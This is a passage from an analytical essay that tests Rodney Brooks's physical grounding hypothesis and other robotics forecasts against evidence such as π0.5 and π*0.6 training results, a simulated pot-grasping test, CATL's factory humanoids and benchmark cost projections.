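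If robots lack data, they should improve steadily as engineers add more recordings, including recordings of other robots. π0.5's improvement as engineers added homes to its training data fits this well. A test in Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* suggests that some of what robots lack is easy to supply. A language model controlling a simulated robot recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to carry it. When the testers added a hint to hold the pot by its handles, the robot lifted it steadily with both hands. Any current chatbot can explain how to pick up a pot, so the model probably had the knowledge and failed to use it.

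A real need for bodily learning would show up in a comparison of two identical robots running the same model. Engineers would give one a growing supply of other robots' recordings and let the other spend the same amount of time on its own trial and error. If the first stops improving well short of human skill, however many recordings it gets, and the second goes on to match people, then recordings can't replace bodily learning. If the first robot also reaches human skill, then recordings can replace it.

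Nobody has run this comparison on a large enough scale. The closest is Physical Intelligence's π\*0.6, from November 2025, which learned from demonstrations, human corrections and its own attempts. This practice more than doubled the amount of work it completed on some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso. So practice helps, but more demonstrations might have helped as much. Even if robots turn out to need practice at the end of their training, that would not establish Brooks's much stronger claim that all of a system's knowledge has to come through its sensors.

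Poor hardware and a shortage of data currently seem enough to explain most of the gap. The speed of progress over three months in late 2026 supports this explanation, since robots did not get new bodies in that time.

### Verdicts under the wide reading

Brooks's physical grounding hypothesis still stands on the wide reading. No system that learned without a body can do the range of physical work that people do, even with a capable robot and some practice. But no system that learned with a body can do it either, so this only weakly supports the reason he gave. The verdict would change if a model could run a kitchen as well as a person steering the same robot, and its developers had documented that they used no robot data.

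His comparison with Klingon was wrong, because language models give robots useful instructions. His prediction that no viable robot application would make serious use of such models before 2030 still holds, and at $115 per completed task the leading models are too expensive to disprove it soon.

The forecast about dexterity also still stands. Brooks added that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away, and this prediction is more likely to prove wrong. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs, and claims they work at human speed with 99 percent reliability. If CATL makes money from them, the prediction will have failed within months of Brooks making it.

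Harnad's prediction that one might as well discard the language model has failed. Moravec's forecast has partly failed. Reasoning and robotics are joining, as he predicted, but robotics was not the main source of common sense.

Optimistic forecasts have done no better. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020. Both were wrong. Playground now calculates that if progress continues at the pace of autumn 2026, the best system will finish about nine in ten of the hardest tasks on its real-robot benchmark within a year, for about $12 each. That forecast can be checked in November 2027.
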